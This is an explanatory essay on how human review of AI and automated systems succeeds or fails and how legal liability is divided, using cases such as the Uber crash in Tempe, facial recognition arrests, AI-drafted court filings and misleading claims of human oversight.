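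Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that people caught this mistake shortly before the planned operation. By then the false claim had got past the analyst, anyone who approved the report for circulation, and at least some of the people who read it and began to plan. The analyst either did not check the chatbot's answer against the original material or checked it and missed the mistake.

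Judging the later readers by the same standard would be unfair. Someone who receives a finished intelligence report normally sees the analyst's conclusion but not all the material behind it. If the report did not mention the chatbot, its readers had no particular reason to ask how the analyst had identified the cargo. The standard disclosure that Vice Admiral Whitworth described for AI-made intelligence products at another agency could have warned them, if it had stayed attached when others copied the claim into their own plans.

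A series of checks is much weaker if each reviewer trusts the one before. Suppose three people review a report and each catches half the mistakes that reach them. If they check independently, one mistake in eight gets past all three. If the second and third assume the first has done the work, half the mistakes get through, even though all three people approved the report.

The military could reasonably say that the system worked, because someone found the mistake and no one boarded the ship. How reassuring that is depends on how they found it. Officials would probably catch the next mistake if they routinely trace the sources of any intelligence that could lead to a clash with China, but they might not if they caught this one only because an officer happened to know something about the cargo. A log of who raised the doubt, and what prompted them, would show which happened.

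Even a good final check misses some mistakes. One that catches 80% of the mistakes reaching it misses one for every four it catches. The people who run the check know about the four, but they may learn of the fifth only when an operation goes wrong. Each late catch is therefore also a reason to look at the earlier stages, where mistakes are easier to correct. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes officials warning that military AI mishaps could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations". That warning applies most to operations that leave little time for a last check.

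The incident also shows how easily blame can shift between a person and a machine. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification of the material to an analyst in its one-line summary and to the chatbot in the article below. Both descriptions are fair, because the analyst accepted the chatbot's wrong answer. If forces had boarded the ship, a spokesperson could truthfully have said that a human analyst had assessed the cargo and that human commanders had made the final decision.

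### Successes that nobody investigates

Successful reviews sometimes become public. In a 2026 incident report, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, described how a human reviewer rejected a harmful code change.

Such accounts are scarce partly because a successful review leaves little to investigate. The inspector general looked into Omnilert after receiving several complaints. When reviewers cancel a false alert and nobody calls the police, the students may never know that the software flagged one of them, so they have no reason to complain. Omnilert's thousands of alerts probably include many such successes, so a reader who knew only about Kenwood would underrate the reviewers.

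Some failures go unnoticed too. If reviewers wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun and the student carrying it goes home without using it, no one may find out. A person whom police wrongly treat as a suspect may learn only that officers made some inquiries. Investigations therefore concentrate on failures that someone noticed and reported, often because a victim was frightened or a source was willing to talk. They leave out unnoticed failures as well as unnoticed successes, so nobody can use them to calculate how often human review works.

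They are better at showing how a review can fail. Before October 2025, the school system might have assumed that a correct decision by its safety staff would be enough to prevent an armed response. The events of one evening disproved that and exposed particular faults, such as an easily missed text message, which the school system can fix without knowing how often they cause trouble.

A random audit, like the one that could test Cigna's denials, would include cases that drew no attention. If an inspector checked 300 randomly chosen cancelled alerts and found that none had led to a police response, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If police had responded to six of the 300, the estimated rate would be 2%, and Kenwood would look less like a rare accident. New reviewers could also check the same images to estimate how many alerts the first reviewers had wrongly cancelled.

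## Who was held liable

Investigators can list several causes for one failure, but prosecutors, judges and professional bodies have to decide who answers for it. Some critics of human oversight expect them to pick the wrong person. On this view, the reviewer is a liability shield, whose presence lets an organisation avoid or reduce its own legal responsibility. Set out in steps, the argument is:

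1. A person stands between the system and the harm.
2. Fault attaches to the last human decision before the harm.
3. The person who made that decision lacked the means to prevent the harm.
4. So the organisation escapes liability.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps, which show that someone may take blame they don't deserve. The organisation escapes only if blaming that person rules out blaming anyone else. A court can find a driver and a carmaker both at fault for one crash, or make an employer pay for an employee's mistake. The argument must also assume that once the authorities have an individual to blame, they leave the organisation alone. That could be true of criminal prosecutions but not of claims for damages.

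### Why designers might want someone to blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the person in the third step as a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, a mistake the panel had made more likely.

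Elish's term covers all blame, including blame from newspapers and colleagues. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply the idea to the courts and propose the name "legal crumple zone". They argue that as long as liability falls on whoever was involved at the moment of harm, designers gain by putting someone there, whether or not that person can affect the result. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from software is more likely to be liable than the developer, although the law is still uncertain. A developer therefore has a reason to leave the final diagnosis to a doctor. IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor, is covered by malpractice insurance.

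American law gives other advantages to systems that involve a human. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises a health professional can usually avoid approval as a medical device if the professional can review the basis for its advice. Duke University's developers worked with officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch, their sepsis warning system, qualified for this exemption. The exemption depends on what the designer intends, so the software may keep it even if a doctor never reviews the advice. Green found a similar loophole in rules on "solely automated" decisions.

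Human review can also protect a government decision from legal challenge. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that their school district had denied them due process by using software scores that nobody would explain. If an official had considered each score and given reasons, the teachers would have had a harder case, even if the official nearly always agreed with the software.

Sometimes the law requires a person to be involved. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so a program that recommends drugs needs one of them to sign, although the rule was not written with software in mind. Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for often adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses without deciding what the human is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person might be there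 to correct errors, take over in a breakdown, explain the decision, or answer for it. Someone whose name is on a decision can be well placed to answer for it but have little ability to correct it.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person had reviewed. Human review seems to have helped a great deal, though the two groups of cases may have differed, so it may not explain the whole improvement. The agency could truthfully have told everyone in the second group that a human had reviewed their case, even though nearly half of them were falsely accused.

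Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for such systems as a whole, including the humans in them, as regulators do for railways and nuclear reactors. They do not argue for or against having humans in these systems. They explain why an organisation might want a human to absorb liability, but whether the law allows this depends on how the authorities treat real cases.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

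A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, best fits the argument. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was a human on the loop, meaning the car kept going unless she intervened. Video showed her looking down for about a third of the trip, and her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages.

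A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no charges. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber on a safety campaign and so passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain this conclusion in any detail.

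The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to prevent complacency, and it attributed all of these failures to the company's safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

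The details reflect badly on Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change erased the tracking history it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Once the software recognised an emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to reduce false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its managers could watch recordings of drivers at work but rarely did.

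Even so, Vasquez seems to have had the means to prevent the crash. At 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 108 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 55 metres to stop. Herzberg would have become visible in the headlights later than the sensors detected her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The better complaint is that Uber had given Vasquez the job of watching a machine that seldom needs help, which people do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone away.

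*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that accidents arise from a combination of factors and often have no single root cause. It favors generally assuming that operators act in good faith on the information they have. That assumption is hard to apply to a driver whose phone was streaming a talent show. But the wider point still holds, because a more careful driver would also have been in a car with a one-second delay and no second crew member.

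Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms, and Arizona suspended the company's road tests. The NTSB cannot punish anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages, so its findings about Uber had limited legal effect.

The crash therefore supports a narrow version of the argument. Only the human operator was convicted, although her employer had done much to cause the crash. It is unclear whether Uber avoided prosecution because the car had an operator. Prosecutors might have declined to charge the company even if the driver's seat had been empty, since crimes are usually harder to prove against a company than against a person.

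### Employers pay for their reviewers' mistakes

A human reviewer can make an organisation's position worse in a claim for damages. In the United States, Britain and many other countries, an employer is liable for harm that an employee negligently causes while doing the job, so the injured person does not have to prove that the employer itself did anything wrong.

Suppose a hospital's software misses bleeding on a patient's brain scan. If nobody reviewed the scan, the patient has to show that the hospital was careless in how it chose or used the software, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product. Either claim may require expert evidence about a program the patient cannot inspect. If a radiologist employed by the hospital approved the scan, the patient can instead call another radiologist to testify that a competent doctor would have seen the bleeding. A hospital that announces "a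 radiologist checks every scan" has told the patient's lawyer whose negligence to look for, and it will have to pay if the lawyer finds any.

The same rule limits how much Amazon can gain by citing "user error". If the user works for Amazon, an outsider with a legal claim can generally treat the error as Amazon's. The phrase can shift responsibility away from Amazon only when the user is a customer or someone else it does not employ.

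A jury may divide the blame even when the driver accepts responsibility. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed a woman and seriously injured a man. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and accepted responsibility. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, although under the second step of the liability-shield argument the driver's acceptance should have settled who was liable. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

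Regulators can also act against a company for how it prepared its reviewers. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to alert shop staff to suspected thieves. Staff responded to the alerts, and some followed, searched or publicly accused people whom the software had wrongly matched. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to train and supervise those employees and failing to test the system's accuracy. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. The judge in the Cigna case was also unpersuaded by the argument that doctors had signed the denials.

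Employers can avoid some of this liability by using independent contractors, whose mistakes they are much less likely to be held liable for. Many American hospitals, for example, rely on doctors they do not employ. A company that hires freelancers to review its AI's output may be trying to save money, but it may also be shifting legal risk onto people who can't afford it. Employees can also take the blame even when the company pays, because it can settle the claim and then dismiss the reviewer.

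### The detective in Kentucky

Police cases in the United States follow a different rule, so how blame is divided between an officer and a department matters more than usual. In early November 2026, federal judge Chad Meredith allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Osorio was jailed on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to the lawsuit, Kilmer relied on the match alone.

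Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith refused it at this stage, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He was ruling on what Osorio alleges, so Kilmer can still produce evidence that he did other work on the case, and he could win.

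An arrest warrant is also a form of human oversight, because police must persuade a judge or another judicial officer to approve it. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued this one if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. On that account, the judicial officer who approved the warrant was another human reviewer, with full authority but inadequate information. Meredith focused on Kilmer, who had controlled what that reviewer knew, whereas the liability-shield argument would blame whoever approved the warrant last.

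Under Florence's police policy, a match is only an investigative lead and cannot establish identity by itself, according to the lawsuit. This weakens the detective's defense, because he can hardly say that nobody told him a match was not enough, but it helps the department. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, someone who sues an American city for violating the Constitution has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. The usual rule that employers are liable for employees' mistakes does not apply, and poor training counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk. Florence could answer that its written policy forbade what the detective did.

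That gives police chiefs an easy way to move legal risk onto their officers. Writing "matches are investigative leads only" takes almost no effort, while teaching officers how to check a lead and auditing whether they do takes a lot. The written policy is still useful, since it is correct and some officers will follow it. But if officers routinely ignore it and their superiors know, a claimant can argue that the custom is the real policy.

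Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida may show how well that argument works. Police arrested Dillon, a 52-year-old man from Fort Myers, after software matched him with someone who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that the city's policy described matches as leads, but Dillon says officers had no clear rules for checking them. An investigator noted a "93% match". Dillon says this was misleading because the score measures how similar two images are, not how likely he is to have committed the crime. An officer who takes it as a probability of guilt will see little reason to investigate further.

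Dillon is suing both individuals and institutions. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names two individuals, the city, and the sheriff of Jacksonville in his official capacity. The original, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs the matching system for police across the state. The amended version drops that sheriff, so the system's operator is no longer a defendant.

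Officers who rely on a facial recognition match are not always held liable. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. She spent ten hours in jail and faced charges, which prosecutors later dropped. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the case against the officer. The victim had also picked out Woodruff's photograph, but as with Alvi Choudhury, this check depended on the software's choice of face. If courts accept such corroboration, officers can protect themselves with a second check that repeats much of the first.

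An officer who loses such a case seldom pays. In a 2014 study of American police forces, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money recovered in civil rights suits, and their employers paid nearly all the rest. In England and Wales, the chief constable is liable by statute for wrongs that officers commit on duty, so the College of Policing's similar guidance on "investigative leads only" would not by itself protect a force from paying. In both places, a policy can therefore shift blame onto an officer more easily than it can make the officer pay damages.

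### The lawyer who filed the wrong draft

Sometimes the last human in the process had the means to prevent the harm. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), considered a petition from lawyer Barry Leff that cited a non-existent case and misdescribed real ones. Leff said he normally has AI software do the research and write a first draft, then checks every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so this time, but had made his final edits to the wrong version and filed the AI's draft by mistake. He sent the court the petition he had meant to file.

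The court rejected the excuse on 12 August and referred Leff to the Florida Bar, which regulates lawyers, for possible discipline. It held that filing the wrong draft does not excuse failing to verify the citations in the document filed. By that reasoning, even a careful review of another version doesn't count. Three people at Kenwood High School had likewise made the right decision about a gun alert, but it protected nobody because the principal acted on the alert they had cancelled.

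The corrected petition made matters worse for Leff. In it, he still argued that the court could hear the case, and he cited none of the decisions to the contrary, which went back to at least 1979. The court concluded that he had breached his duty of competence even if his account was true. This is unusually good evidence about a claimed review, because the judges could compare the drafts from before and after the check. Leff had apparently removed the invented cases but missed that the whole argument was wrong. His promise to confirm in future that he is filing the right draft would not fix that problem.

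The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a ruling on a man who said he had "inadvertently" filed an early draft containing false quotations. The judge found that other parts of his explanation were misrepresentations. Judges Neals and Wingate also told the Senate that an early draft had reached the public docket. Some of these accounts are surely true, since people do attach the wrong file, but anyone who skipped the review can say the same thing. If courts accepted this explanation without evidence, the duty to check would be almost unenforceable.

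Lawyers cannot plead ignorance of the technology either. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), another Florida appeal court quoted a federal ruling that if ignorance was ever an excuse, it "is certainly no longer so". The Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rule on court filings in May 2026. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* quotes the court's warning that AI tools can produce plausible but invented authorities.

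Leff was not a moral crumple zone, because he chose the software, set his own timetable, had the training to check its work and could have declined to file. The rule that a lawyer answers for every filing works because the lawyer has the power to prevent mistakes. The rule would be much harder to defend if applied to a junior associate whose firm allows five minutes for each AI-written brief, unless the court also looked at the partners who set that pace.

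### When a public statement has legal force

Courts in these cases mostly judged what people did. A public statement about human review can also create liability by itself, but a press release is usually not a contract. The Cigna plaintiffs had a stronger position than most readers of a company's website because they could cite promises in their own health plans.

Consumer protection law reaches further than contract law. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The Commission does not have to prove intent to deceive, and it looks at the overall impression the words create, so literal truth is not a complete defence. A company that tells patients its medical chatbot's answers are "subject to human oversight" might be able to prove that an engineer can switch the chatbot off. The claim could still be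 deceptive if most patients would take it to mean that someone medically qualified checks the answers, and they use the service for that reason.

Debt collection offers a good precedent. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm. The Bureau alleged that automated processes and non-lawyer staff produced the firm's lawsuits, and that the lawyers' signatures misled people into thinking a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. One lawyer had signed more than 130,000 suits in two years. Spending all 4,000 working hours in that period on the suits would have allowed less than two minutes for each. The firm and its partners agreed in 2015 to pay $3.1 million.

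In 2014, a federal judge in New Jersey reached a similar conclusion about another firm, whose lawyer had spent about four seconds approving a suit against a man named Bock. An appeals court later set that judgment aside so that the judge could first decide whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm that allows someone to sue. Debt collection rules are stricter than general consumer law, so neither case settles what a chatbot company may say. But both show that a regulator or a judge can treat a person's signature as a claim that the person reviewed something, and can test that claim against the caseload and the time spent.

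US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, and regulators have already applied it to false claims about how much work humans do. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help. The company hid human involvement, which is the reverse of falsely claiming human oversight. The same law would cover an insurer that falsely told shareholders its doctors review every refusal, if the risk of lawsuits mattered to the share price.

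Securities law also gives companies a reason to be vague. Courts often dismiss claims about wording too general for an investor to rely on, and many statements about future plans are protected if they come with proper warnings. "We are committed to responsible human oversight" is therefore safer for a company than "a doctor reads every file". Saying nothing is safer still, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth. A company that boasts of its reviewers but omits that they spend four seconds on each case takes a risk it could have avoided by not mentioning the reviewers.

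Different rules apply to public bodies. English courts can enforce a "legitimate expectation" if an authority has made a promise that is clear, unambiguous and without relevant qualification. If a council told benefit claimants that a caseworker would read every automated refusal before it took effect, someone refused without that review could ask a judge to overturn the decision. The council might still win by showing a strong enough public interest in breaking the promise. A statement that "officers remain at the heart of our decisions" would give the claimant almost nothing to enforce.

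American courts seldom hold the government to an official's informal remarks, but they often require agencies to follow their own formal rules. Admiral Cooper's statement that humans "will always make final decisions" was an informal remark in a video. If the Pentagon put the same words in a binding regulation that defined "final decision" and required a record of each one, officers could at least face discipline for ignoring it. The families in Minab probably still couldn't enforce it, because American courts are very reluctant to review decisions made in combat.
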